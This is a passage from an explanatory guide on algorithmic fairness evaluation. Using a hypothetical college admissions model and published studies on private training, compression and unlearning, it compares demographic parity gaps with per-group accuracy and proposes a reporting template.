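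The college should also look at the false positive rate and the false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate), so that it can decide which mistake matters more instead of counting both equally.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, recommend equal overall accuracy as a criterion only where people agree on the right answers and every mistake does the same harm, as when deciding whether to offer someone left- or right-handed scissors. They also point out that the harm from a given kind of mistake depends on how the system is used. If police use facial recognition to look for wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. If a government uses it to check that visa holders are reporting as required, a missed match can lead to deportation.

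### Accuracy when base rates differ

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. A model that always predicted a low income would be 69.0% accurate for men and 88.7% accurate for women. The accuracy difference would be 19.7 points, although the parity gap would be zero because everyone gets the same prediction. A model that always predicted a high income would be more accurate for men, at 31.0% compared with 11.3% for women.

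A model that approves people at random can still be more accurate for one group than another. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented example with 8,000 mortgage applications. One third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 younger workers. In each group, the model approves 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, which is no better than chance. It satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. On these figures, it is 57% accurate for experienced workers and 66% accurate for younger ones, so it looks better for the group that seldom repays.

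One solution is to compare the model's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of always predicting that group's most common outcome. Before any debiasing, Zhao and Gordon's income model was about 80.5% accurate for men and 92.0% for women. Always predicting a low income would have been 11.5 points less accurate for men, but only 3.3 points less accurate for women. So although the model was more accurate for women, it improved less on what we could predict from their base rate alone.

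When one outcome is rare, a model can become useless even though its accuracy drops only slightly. If a change made the income model predict a low income for everyone, its accuracy for women would fall by only 3.3 points, but it would be wrong about every woman with a high income.

### Groups that are harder to predict

Some groups have lower accuracy because the available information says less about them. Zhao and Gordon include this in an upper bound on the difference between two groups' error rates:

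- difference in error rates ≤ noise in A + noise in B + distance between the groups' features + disagreement between their best rules

The noise in a group is the error rate of a model that predicts, for each combination of features, whichever outcome is more common among the group's members with those features. No model that uses only those features can have a lower error rate for that group.

The third term measures how differently the features are distributed in the two groups. The fourth is the share of people for whom the two groups' best rules would give different answers, in whichever group that share is smaller.

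Suppose the application form sorts students into "strong" and "weak" profiles:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a strong profile | 37.5% | 25% |
| Strong profiles who would pass | 90% | 70% |
| Weak profiles who would pass | 10% | 30% |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| Noise | 10% | 30% |
| Best possible accuracy | 90% | 70% |

The best rule for both groups is to accept strong profiles and reject weak ones. It is 20 points less accurate for group B because the form is less predictive of who will pass in that group. No other rule based on these profiles could improve accuracy for group B.

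Zhao and Gordon's bound would allow a much larger difference in this case, up to 52.5 points. The noise terms add up to 40 points, the difference in profiles adds 12.5, and the best rules agree, so they add nothing. The bound adds the two noise terms instead of subtracting one from the other, so it can be large even when both groups are equally hard to predict. A high noise level therefore doesn't prove that noise caused an accuracy difference, although it can explain one.

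Noise depends on what the form asks as well as on the people in a group. If the form asked about something that mattered more for group B, such as paid work during term, the noise might fall. Wrong decisions also harm the students whether the cause is a bad model or a bad form.

Noise is a poor explanation for an accuracy drop when both models use the same information. The college's original model got 88% of group B right, so the noise in that group's test data is at most 12% and can't account for the changed model's 36% error rate.

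### What calibration adds

Many classifiers calculate a score, such as a 70% chance of passing, and then turn it into a yes or no. A score is calibrated for a group if it matches what happens, so that 70% of the group's members with a score of 70% pass. In the last example, a model could give strong profiles a score of 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and be perfectly calibrated for both. It would still be less accurate for B, but its scores would correctly reflect that B's results are less certain.

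Calibration isn't enough, though. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) note in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone in a group that group's base rate. Such a model can't be used to predict which members will pass. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones in each group.

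A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, counting ties as half. In the example with profiles, it is 0.89 for group A and 0.66 for group B. Petersen and colleagues also warn that common measures of calibration error are biased in ways that depend on sample size, so comparisons between large and small groups are unreliable. They developed a measure with less of this bias.

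### How accuracy limits the other measures

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove an equation that connects accuracy with calibration and error rates. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group:

- net imbalance + net miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

The terms are as follows.

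- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same true label.
- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual outcomes among people with the same score.
- Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counting a positive outcome as 1 and a negative one as 0.
- The difference in group share is one group's share of the people with positive labels minus its share of the people with negative labels.

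The first two are averages weighted toward labels and scores that are common and include many people from both groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

In the Adult data, women were about 15% of people with high incomes and 38% of people with low incomes. Suppose a model gave everybody a score of 24.6%, the overall base rate. Its mean squared error would be 0.185, and the budget, ignoring its sign, would be 0.185 × 0.234 = 0.043, where 0.234 is the difference between those two shares. Because everyone has the same score, there would be no imbalance, and the whole budget would be miscalibration. The score would be too low for men, 31.0% of whom had high incomes, and too high for women, 11.3% of whom did. If the model turned these scores into a "no" for everyone, the parity gap and the equalized odds gap would both be zero, but checking the scores'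 calibration would reveal the problem.

Halving the mean squared error would halve the total unfairness. A change that leaves the error the same can only move unfairness from one form to another, and a change that raises the error increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements in yes-or-no prediction. They tested several fairness methods on COMPAS and three other datasets. Methods that improved one measure of fairness tended to worsen another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness.

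"Accuracy" here means mean squared error, which may not track the share of correct answers. Like overall accuracy, it hardly changes when the model gets worse for a small group.

A more serious limitation is that the budget is a net total, so opposite kinds of unfairness can cancel. When base rates are equal, the difference in group share is zero and so is the budget, however bad the model is. Among the people the college's changed model accepts, 85% in group A and 55% in group B would pass. Among those it rejects, 10% in A and 30% in B would have passed. These two differences cancel exactly in the weighted average, and so do the differences in the true and false positive rates. The identity is correct, but its total is zero for a model that got 240 more people in group B wrong, so an evaluator needs to look at the separate differences as well as their total. Elzayn and Goldin stress that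 they aren't claiming such offsets are ethically acceptable.

### Biased labels and the case for parity

Accuracy, error rates and calibration all depend on the labels. Suppose half of the students in each group deserve to pass, but the examiners wrongly fail 100 of every 1,000 students in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% for A and 40% for B. One model reproduces the examiners' decisions exactly, and another correctly identifies every student who deserves to pass and every student who doesn't.

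| | Copies the examiners | Identifies deserving students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded results, A | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on recorded results, B | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on deserved results, B | 90% | 100% |
| Demographic parity gap | 10 points | 0 |

Measured against the recorded results, a model that repeats the injustice in them looks better than one that doesn't, and only the parity gap suggests otherwise. Grazioso and colleagues call equal accuracy a "conservative" criterion because a model that reproduces the labels perfectly always satisfies it, even if the labels are unjust.

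*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this kind of mismeasurement the "biased ruler" effect. It compared a medical imaging model's performance on systematically biased labels with its performance on gold-standard ones. It also found that training on the biased labels amplified the bias. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training lowered the group's true positive rate and affected fairness considerably more than having too few of the group's records did.

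A common complaint about demographic parity is that it rules out a perfect predictor. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) makes this complaint for cases where the link between group and outcome is unobjectionable, but defenders of parity can reply that people often object to that very link. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) treats enforcing parity as a way of learning from labels that are themselves wrong. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), if the groups would have equal base rates in a fair world, a model that is accurate about that world will also satisfy parity. The apparent trade-off between parity and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy in the unfair world.

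Demographic parity can also be used when there are no reliable labels. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) asks what an employer is looking for in a candidate and how anyone would measure it. Past records are often a rough approximation of this and include personal prejudices. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) describes the ability to check and enforce parity without labels as parity's "distinctive advantage". The paper's method trains the model on labelled data and uses a separate, unlabelled set to bring the groups' selection rates together.

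There is also a moral argument, which Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine by separating people's innate potential from their actual abilities, and both of these from what a test measures. Two kinds of bias could make group B look weaker:

- measurement bias, if its students are just as able but the exam understates their ability;
- "life's bias", if they had the same potential but went to worse schools, so fewer of them can now pass.

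If the groups are equally able and only the measurements differ, demographic parity corrects the error. Life's bias is harder to deal with because the labels may be accurate. The students were treated unjustly, but more of them really would fail the course, and admitting them without extra teaching might not help them.

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the justice of measured differences can't by itself settle whether to require parity. They give two counterexamples to the rule that parity should be required exactly when those differences come from injustice or measurement error. Biased labels may also not be the explanation for a gap. *How to be fair?* works out what data would look like if groups had equal base rates and bias had altered the labels, and finds this explanation improbable for one of its datasets. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before relying on parity.

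The case for parity gives a stronger reason to distrust accuracy than to trust the parity gap. Parity can correct how many people in group B get a place, but it does not identify the students whom the examiners had failed unfairly, because choosing students by lottery would also satisfy it.

The college can at least ask how biased its labels would have to be to explain group B's accuracy drop. Suppose the changed model reversed the minimum of 240 decisions, accepting 120 more students who failed and rejecting 120 more who passed. If the examiners' only fault was to fail capable students, the 120 extra rejections are still mistakes. The drop would disappear only if all 120 of the extra students accepted had deserved to pass. That would be extreme bias, but much less might explain a drop of two or three points.

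Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, describe a way to look for biased labels without having correct ones. They train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the rest, and repeat this with different parts until every record has a prediction. They then count the labels that differ from the model's confident predictions, and compare the number and direction of these disagreements between groups. At the college, a large number of confident "pass" predictions for group B students who had failed would be a reason to re-mark their exams, but it wouldn't prove that the marking was biased, because the predictions could be wrong. The method could also miss a bias so consistent that the model learned to copy it.

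### Closing the gap by making one group worse off

The college could remove the changed model's 24-point accuracy difference by giving wrong answers to another 2,160 people in group A. Accuracy would then be 64% in both groups, but nobody in group B would be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "levelling down" and argue that common fairness methods encourage it.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could start by moving some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", choosing those about whom the system is least certain. This would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, moving more Black patients would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remained, the developers could still close it by moving white patients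 from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients would then have undetected cancer, with no benefit to Black patients.

Fairness methods require two groups' rates to be equal without specifying how high the rates should be. Of the models that meet this requirement, developers usually choose the most accurate. The way to equalise the rates that loses the least accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

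Mittelstadt and colleagues used the Adult data to run the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide, with a more flexible model than the guide's. They equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, on the German Credit data, gave a similar result. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether the losses were necessary.

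An alternative to requiring equal selection rates is to set a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult data, raising this minimum brought women's selection rate up to men's without lowering men's, but the model was less accurate than under ordinary parity. A lower minimum, which gave women the same selection rate as ordinary parity but left men's rate unchanged, preserved more accuracy. These trade-offs were measured on the training data, so results for new people could be less clear-cut.

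A minimum selection rate is harder to apply when places are scarce. If the college has only 4,000 places, admitting more of group B means admitting fewer of group A. There is no such fixed limit on correct predictions, although using a single rule for both groups can still force a trade-off between their accuracies.

Levelling down may sometimes be justified as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing any marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could hold back a model's performance for the majority until the model worked acceptably for everyone. But they think such arguments rarely fit machine learning, where levelling down is usually unintentional and nobody has to justify it.

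They don't object to using differences between groups as a warning, but choosing a model because its difference is small is dangerous. The college could instead set a minimum accuracy for each group, say 85%. The original model would pass, with 88% in both groups. The changed model would fail because of group B, and making group A's predictions equally bad wouldn't help it pass.

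## What studies of changed models found

An evaluator needs each group's accuracy to check whether a changed model meets a minimum for every group, but few published studies report it alongside the parity gap. Some report only accuracy, and others report the parity gap with only overall accuracy. The changes these studies examine were usually made to protect privacy, save memory or delete someone's records, rather than to improve fairness.

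### Private training

Differentially private training makes it hard to tell, by studying a model, whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In ordinary training, each record contributes a correction to the model, called its gradient, and a record that the model fits badly tends to have a large one. Private training adds two steps:

1. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed limit down to that limit ("clipping").
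2. It adds random noise to the total before correcting the model.

The privacy budget, written ε, limits how much the model can reveal about any one record. A smaller ε means stronger protection, which usually takes more noise.

A small group contributes little to the total, so noise can obscure its contribution. If the model also fits the group badly, clipping removes more of what the group contributes. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, reproduced an extreme case that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had published in 2019, using images of handwritten digits instead of people. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Private training then lowered accuracy on 8s by 68 points, from 93% to 25%, but lowered accuracy on 2s by only 7 points. With all 5,851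 images, accuracy on 8s had also dropped by only 7 points.

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, found a similar pattern with photographs. They trained models to detect smiles in 30,000 pictures from the CelebA dataset, and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%, or 30 pictures. When men made up 30% of the data, private training widened the accuracy difference between women and men by about 5%, even with a loose privacy budget of 16.2. When men made up 0.1%, the difference widened by 19% with that budget and by 52% with a tighter budget of 4.98.

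The strictest privacy budget, 1.15, often produced a smaller accuracy difference than the looser ones. In the data with 10% men, the model trained under this budget had an overall accuracy of 71%, compared with 92% without private training. Its accuracy was more similar for men and women because it had become much worse at recognising smiles in general. Farrand and colleagues also measured demographic parity, but gave the results only as a chart. In the most unbalanced data, the model with the strictest budget did better on parity but worse on the difference in true positive rates.

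### When the majority loses more

Xu and colleagues then trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on the Adult data and on a Dutch census. The third pair of rows below comes from a sample of the Dutch data that they deliberately made unbalanced.

| Data | Group | People | Original accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 points |
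| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 points |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 points |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, unbalanced | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 8.6 points |
| Dutch, unbalanced | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 24.0 points |

On the Adult dataset, men, who were the majority, lost more accuracy than women. They also lost more in a sample with 14,000 people of each sex (5.4 points against 1.9), so their larger numbers were not the cause. In the full Dutch data, men lost three times as much as women even though the groups were almost the same size. When two thirds of the women were removed, women lost more than men. Group size clearly matters, but it doesn't by itself determine which group a change will hurt.

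Xu and colleagues attribute the accuracy drops to large gradients, which a group can have because it is small or because its data are harder for the model to fit. To test whether size alone was responsible, they reweighted the records so that each group counted equally. On the Adult dataset, this did not change the accuracy drop for either sex. On the unbalanced Dutch dataset, it overcorrected, so that men's accuracy fell by 14.2 points and women's rose by 2.5.

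Their own remedy gives each group its own clipping limit:

- group's limit = base limit × (1 + share of the group's gradients above the base limit / share of everyone's gradients above it)

With these limits, accuracy on Adult fell 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women. On the unbalanced Dutch data it fell 2.8 and 4.4. Some of this improvement probably comes from looser clipping in general, because the formula puts every group's limit above the base. That can't explain all of it, though. When Xu and colleagues raised a single limit fivefold in the digits experiment, accuracy still fell 11 points on 8s and only 1.5 on 2s. With separate limits, it fell 4.3 points on 8s and 2.8 on 2s.

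Men may have lost more accuracy on Adult for a simpler reason: the original model's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone was larger for them. After private training, the model was 68.7% accurate for men and 88.4% for women, about the same as that rule, so private training seems to have removed almost all of the advantage.

Xu and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how the parity gap changed. If the private model predicted a low income for nearly everyone, the gap would have been close to zero.

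### Private training with the parity gap alongside

More recent experiments do report the gap. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, trained small neural networks without privacy and with five different privacy budgets, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives three of the comparisons. The COMPAS comparison is between African American defendants and all others. The biographies come from 37,900 professors and nurses, in equal numbers, and the model predicts each person's profession.

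| Data and groups | Privacy budget | Overall accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | None | 68.2% | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| COMPAS, race | 1 | 67.8% | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.1 | 59.0% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Adult, sex | None | 82.9% | 0.184 | 0.136 |
| Adult, sex | 1 | 82.5% | 0.185 | 0.216 |
| Adult, sex | 0.1 | 75.1% | 0.187 | 0.253 |
| Biographies, sex | None | 96.0% | 0.523 | 0.070 |
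| Biographies, sex | 1 | 94.4% | 0.514 | 0.087 |
| Biographies, sex | 0.1 | 56.0% | 0.079 | 0.078 |

The biographies are the clearest case. Without private training, the model was right 96% of the time and had a parity gap of 52 points, because far more of the men were professors. With the strictest privacy budget, the gap shrank to 8 points, but the model was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Someone choosing by the parity gap would pick the second model, even though it could barely tell professors from nurses. Heavy noise pushes the groups' selection rates together without making the system any fairer, and Naidu warns against choosing the strictest budget for this reason.

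On COMPAS, the strictest budget roughly halved both the parity gap and the equalized odds gap, but overall accuracy fell by 9 points. Someone comparing only the groups' rates would have thought the model had clearly improved.

The results on the Adult dataset show that a parity gap can also stay the same while a model gets worse. With a budget of 1, the gap hardly changed and overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.136 to 0.216. Checking only the parity gap and overall accuracy would have missed this. With a budget of 0.1, the model was about as accurate as one that predicts a low income for everyone (about 75%), but it still selected men much more often than women, so its parity gap had not narrowed.

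Naidu doesn't report group sizes or group accuracies. The paper's main subject, a new measure of privacy risk, requires each group's accuracy on the training data and on the test data, but the published tables give only the difference between the two. Still, at least one group must have lost at least as much accuracy as the model lost overall. With the strictest budget, one of the COMPAS groups therefore lost at least 9 points, and either men or women in the biographies lost at least 40.

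Naidu also ran two comparisons on newer US census data, but reported the parity gap and not accuracy. The strictest budget narrowed the gap from 0.058 to 0.033 by race and from 0.097 to 0.079 by sex. Given the other results, it would be unwise to treat either change as an improvement.

### Compressed models

Stoychev and Gunes (2022), in *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested three ways of compressing a model:

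- pruning, which removes the connections with the weights closest to zero;
- weight clustering, which replaces similar weights with a single shared value;
- quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely.

In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise eight expressions, such as anger and surprise, in the CK+ dataset, which has 84 women and 39 men. They reported accuracy by sex but did not report the demographic parity gap.

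| Model | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1% | 69.4% | 2.4 points |
| 10% of connections pruned | 59.9% | 75.5% | 15.6 points |
| 50% pruned | 59.9% | 71.1% | 11.2 points |
| 60% pruned | 44.0% | 36.3% | 7.7 points |
| 16 shared weight values | 56.4% | 76.2% | 19.8 points |
| 4 shared weight values | 43.1% | 47.2% | 4.2 points |

Removing just 10% of the connections widened the difference in accuracy between men and women from 2.4 points to 15.6. Accuracy fell by 7 points for women and rose by 6 for men, although women were the majority. At 50% pruning, overall accuracy had dropped from 68% to 64%, which gave little hint of a problem. Quantisation did not change accuracy for either sex.

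The accuracy difference between women and men is a poor guide to how well the most heavily compressed models perform. It was smaller at 60% pruning than at 10%, but at 60% accuracy had fallen by 23 points for women and 33 for men. The model with only four shared values had the smallest difference of any compressed model in the table, but it was wrong more than half the time for both sexes.

These results come from a small test set of 384 images of 37 people. The published percentages correspond to 240 images of women and 144 of men, so at 10% pruning the model got about 17 fewer images of women right and about 9 more images of men. Each video clip supplied three frames of the same expression, which the model would probably get right or wrong together, so the changes could come from as few as six clips of women and three of men. Wide differences also appeared at several other settings, but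 they aren't independent evidence, because every compressed model started from the same network and was tested on the same 37 people.

Stoychev and Gunes did not find the effect in a larger dataset, RAF-DB, which has 3,068 test images. The accuracy difference between the sexes was 2.8 percentage points before pruning and between 0.2 and 2.7 points after it. Differences by race and age barely changed either. Stoychev and Gunes suggest that the RAF-DB network had more weights close to zero before pruning, so pruning removed less of what it had learned. Its overall accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.7% after pruning removed 80% of its connections.

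### Why pruning can hurt a small group

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a theory of which groups pruning will hurt. It concerns a group's loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, and sets an upper limit on how much the loss can rise:

- rise in a group's loss ≤ gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change² + smaller terms

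"Gradient" is the size of the group's average gradient in the original model, and "change" is the distance between the original model's weights and the pruned model's. "Curvature" is how sharply the group's loss can bend as the weights move. Curvature tends to be large for groups whose members are close to the cut-off between answers, or whom the model often gets wrong.

Group size affects each group's average gradient. When training has settled, the two groups' total gradients must cancel, because otherwise the model would still be changing. If group A has nine times as many members as group B, as in the college's training data if they match the test data, group B's average gradient must be nine times as large. This raises the limit on how much pruning can increase B's loss. But B's loss may not actually rise by more, and a rise in loss doesn't always change any yes-or-no answers.

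Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a set of face photographs in which 42% of people are white and 7% belong to a mixed category called "Others". As they removed more of the network, accuracy for white people held steady and eventually rose, while accuracy for "Others" fell sharply.

The network in this experiment was trained to predict ethnicity, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret. Its accuracy for white people is the share of them it labels white. If pruning made the network label more of the doubtful faces as white, this accuracy would rise without the network getting any better at telling people apart. The results cover only accuracy, and a parity gap would make little sense here because a perfect model would give each group a different answer.

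Zhang and Chu tested a compressed language model on employment records, a case where the parity gap applies. The gap appeared to shrink with compression, but the evidence for a real change was weak.

### Deleting people's records

If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove that data's influence on any models. Retraining from scratch is slow, so "unlearning" methods adjust the existing model to approximate what retraining would have produced. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2024), Oesterling, Ma and colleagues developed a method for models trained with a fairness penalty.

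To calculate the penalty, they pair each person in one group with each person in the other who has the same true label, average the score differences across these pairs, and square the result. The penalty pushes the model towards equalized odds. Because each person appears in many pairs, deleting one affects the terms for many others, and their method accounts for this in a single update. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the updated model's equalized odds gap can't be much larger than the retrained model's.

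The tests used COMPAS, Adult and a survey of American high-school students, and grouped people by race. The researchers deleted records at random, either only from the minority or only from the majority, and repeated each test five times.

The Adult results show that overall accuracy need not fall when a model loses almost all its information about a minority group. The minority made up about 10% of the data, so deleting minority records equal to 10% of the dataset removed nearly all of them. An ordinary model retrained without those records had an overall accuracy of 82.2%, up from 82.1%.

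Oesterling and colleagues plot the parity gap and the difference in group accuracy for every method, but don't give the numbers. The models with the fairness penalty generally did well on parity. Their accuracy differences were more variable and sometimes larger than those of models without it. Oesterling and colleagues note that the penalty targets true and false positive rates, not accuracy. Some disagreement between the measures is therefore to be expected when base rates differ.

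### Training on other models' answers

A model's mistakes can spread if someone uses its answers to train the next model, as in the chains of classifiers that Wyllie and colleagues studied. Each classifier's decisions can also affect who appears in later data. People a system serves badly may stop using it, which leaves the next model with fewer examples of people like them.

Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by recording how often each classifier gave each answer to each group, then drawing the next classifier's training set from real records in the same proportions. If a classifier rejected most members of the minority, most of the minority records used to train the next one had negative labels.

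In one experiment on CelebA faces, image generators were trained on the output of earlier generators, and classifiers on the labels of earlier classifiers. Accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. After that, the new data can't be used to measure the group's selection rate or accuracy, so an evaluator would need a test set kept from before the first model.

### Adjusted cut-offs and rare answers

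When a change is meant to improve parity, a better parity figure is expected. In a lending example from the 2026 study *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the model originally predicted default 2.778 times as often for one income group as for another. Adjusting the cut-offs brought the ratio to 0.973, close to perfect parity, by flagging about 40% of every income group as likely to default.

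That could mean many false alarms. If 20% of an income group would default, a model that flags 40% of the group wrongly flags at least 20% of it, even if the model catches every defaulter.

Small parity gaps can also hide errors that a model makes about everyone. *FairLens* (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and found small parity gaps alongside high rates of unsupported inferences.

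The size of the gap can also be misleading when an answer is rare. One gap in *FairLens* was only 0.8 percentage points, but one group's rate was nine times the other's, so the rates must have been about 0.9% and 0.1%. This gap would easily pass a threshold of 0.1 (10 percentage points) but fail the four-fifths threshold.

### How often the two measures disagreed

Only Naidu's figures allow a proper count, and only against overall accuracy. Without the newer census data, they give 20 comparisons between a private model and the ordinary one, at five privacy budgets each for COMPAS by race, Adult by sex, Adult by race and the biographies by sex.

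| | Parity gap narrowed | Parity gap widened |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy fell | 13 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy rose | 0 | 2 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons, accuracy and parity moved in opposite directions. When accuracy fell and the parity gap widened, it widened by at most 0.4 points, too little to alert anyone. Many of the other changes were also tiny, and the two Adult comparisons appear to use the same models, so 15 in 20 is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens elsewhere.

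The other studies that measured both don't give exact figures that can be counted, but when the two measures disagreed, parity was again usually the one that improved. Farrand and colleagues' strictest model looked better on parity and worse on true positive rates. Oesterling and colleagues' fairness penalty helped parity but sometimes widened the accuracy difference. Wyllie and colleagues' attempt to repair their chain of classifiers had the same effect on one set of images. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, a narrower parity gap came with more errors for both sexes.

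When Farrand and colleagues cut the share of men in the data to its lowest level, the parity gap and the accuracy difference both generally got worse.

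## Reporting the measures together and reading the result

Xu and colleagues left out the parity gap and Naidu left out the group accuracies, so neither study shows how a group fared on both measures. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a few figures for each group under each model.

### A report to copy

The first part of the report has one row for each group under each model. These are the college's results, with a 95% interval for each accuracy.

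| Group | Model | People | Base rate | Selection rate | False positive share | False negative share | Accuracy (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 9,000 | 40% | 40% | 6% | 6% | 88% (87.3–88.7%) |
| A | Changed | 9,000 | 40% | 40% | 6% | 6% | 88% (87.3–88.7%) |
| B | Original | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 6% | 6% | 88% (86.0–90.0%) |
| B | Changed | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 18% | 18% | 64% (61.0–67.0%) |

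The second part compares the groups and the models, in percentage points. It keeps the sign of each difference.

| Comparison | Original model | Changed model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, A − B | 0 ± 3.2 | 0 ± 3.2 | 0 ± 3.0 |
| Accuracy difference, A − B | 0 ± 2.1 | 24 ± 3.0 | 24 ± 2.6 |
| Accuracy drop, A | | | 0 |
| Accuracy drop, B | | | 24 ± 2.6 |

The margins in the last column assume that the changed model flipped 240 of group B's decisions, the fewest possible, and none of group A's. A real report would use the actual flips and list how many decisions changed to yes, to no, from wrong to right, and from right to wrong.

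Readers can check each row of the first table, because the selection rate must equal the base rate plus the false positive share minus the false negative share. They can also work out the two rates behind the equalized odds gap:

- true positive rate = 1 − false negative share / base rate
- false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − base rate)

For group B under the changed model, these are 1 − 18/40 = 0.55 and 18/60 = 0.30.

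The report should also say where the test data and labels came from, and how many people it leaves out because their group is unknown.

### Reading the four combinations

The college first needs to decide whether each measure has changed. Suppose it sets a tolerance of 5 points. A measure is steady if the whole interval for its change lies within the tolerance, and changed if the whole interval lies outside it. The college's parity gap is steady (−3.0 to 3.0 points) and its accuracy difference has changed (21.4 to 26.6). If an interval lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside it, the result is unclear and the college needs more data before it can use this guide.

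| Parity gap | Accuracy difference | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Little has changed, or all groups have gained or lost about equally | Each group's accuracy drop and selection rate |
| Steady | Changed | New errors cancel within a group, or one group's predictions have improved | Which group's accuracy moved, then its false positive and false negative shares |
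| Changed | Steady | One kind of error has replaced the other, often because a cut-off moved | The false positive and false negative shares, and which error does more harm |
| Changed | Changed | One group has many new errors of one kind, or predictions have improved and base rates differ | Each group's accuracy drop, then the base rates |

Both measures can stay steady even if every group is worse off. If the changed model had treated group A as it treated group B, accuracy would have fallen to 64% in both groups. The model would have been wrong about 2,400 more students, with no parity gap and no accuracy difference. The decline would still show up in overall accuracy, which would also fall by 24 points. The college should then check for a cause that affects everyone, such as a fault in the input data or a model that gives almost everybody the same answer.

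In the college's case, the parity gap stayed steady but the accuracy difference changed. Accuracy fell for group B, and both of its error shares rose. The college could next check whether someone tuned B's cut-off to preserve parity, and whether the new model had enough training data on B.

The reverse combination can hide harm from anyone who looks only at accuracy. If 60 extra false negatives replaced group B's 60 false positives, accuracy would stay the same, but another 60 capable students would lose their places.

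The two measures can move in opposite directions. In Google's admissions example, perfect decisions would widen the parity gap and remove the accuracy difference without making anyone's predictions worse. In Naidu's experiments, the parity gap often narrowed because the model had become less accurate. If the labels are sound, the accuracy drops distinguish these cases.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

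With enough groups and measures to choose from, an evaluator can nearly always find a summary that makes a model look acceptable. The college should therefore write down its main choices before it runs the comparison.

The college should list the groups it will test, including combinations such as women in group B, and any other division that could affect the result. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely to be admitted overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. If group B's students mostly applied for harder courses, the college would need results by course as well. Each extra division means smaller groups and more chances of a false alarm, so the list should be short or the tests should correct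 for the number of groups.

The minimum group size should follow from the tolerance. To measure an accuracy of about 88% to within 5 points, the college needs roughly 160 people. For a selection rate of about 40%, it needs roughly 370. A universal cut-off such as 30 records can't guarantee this precision.

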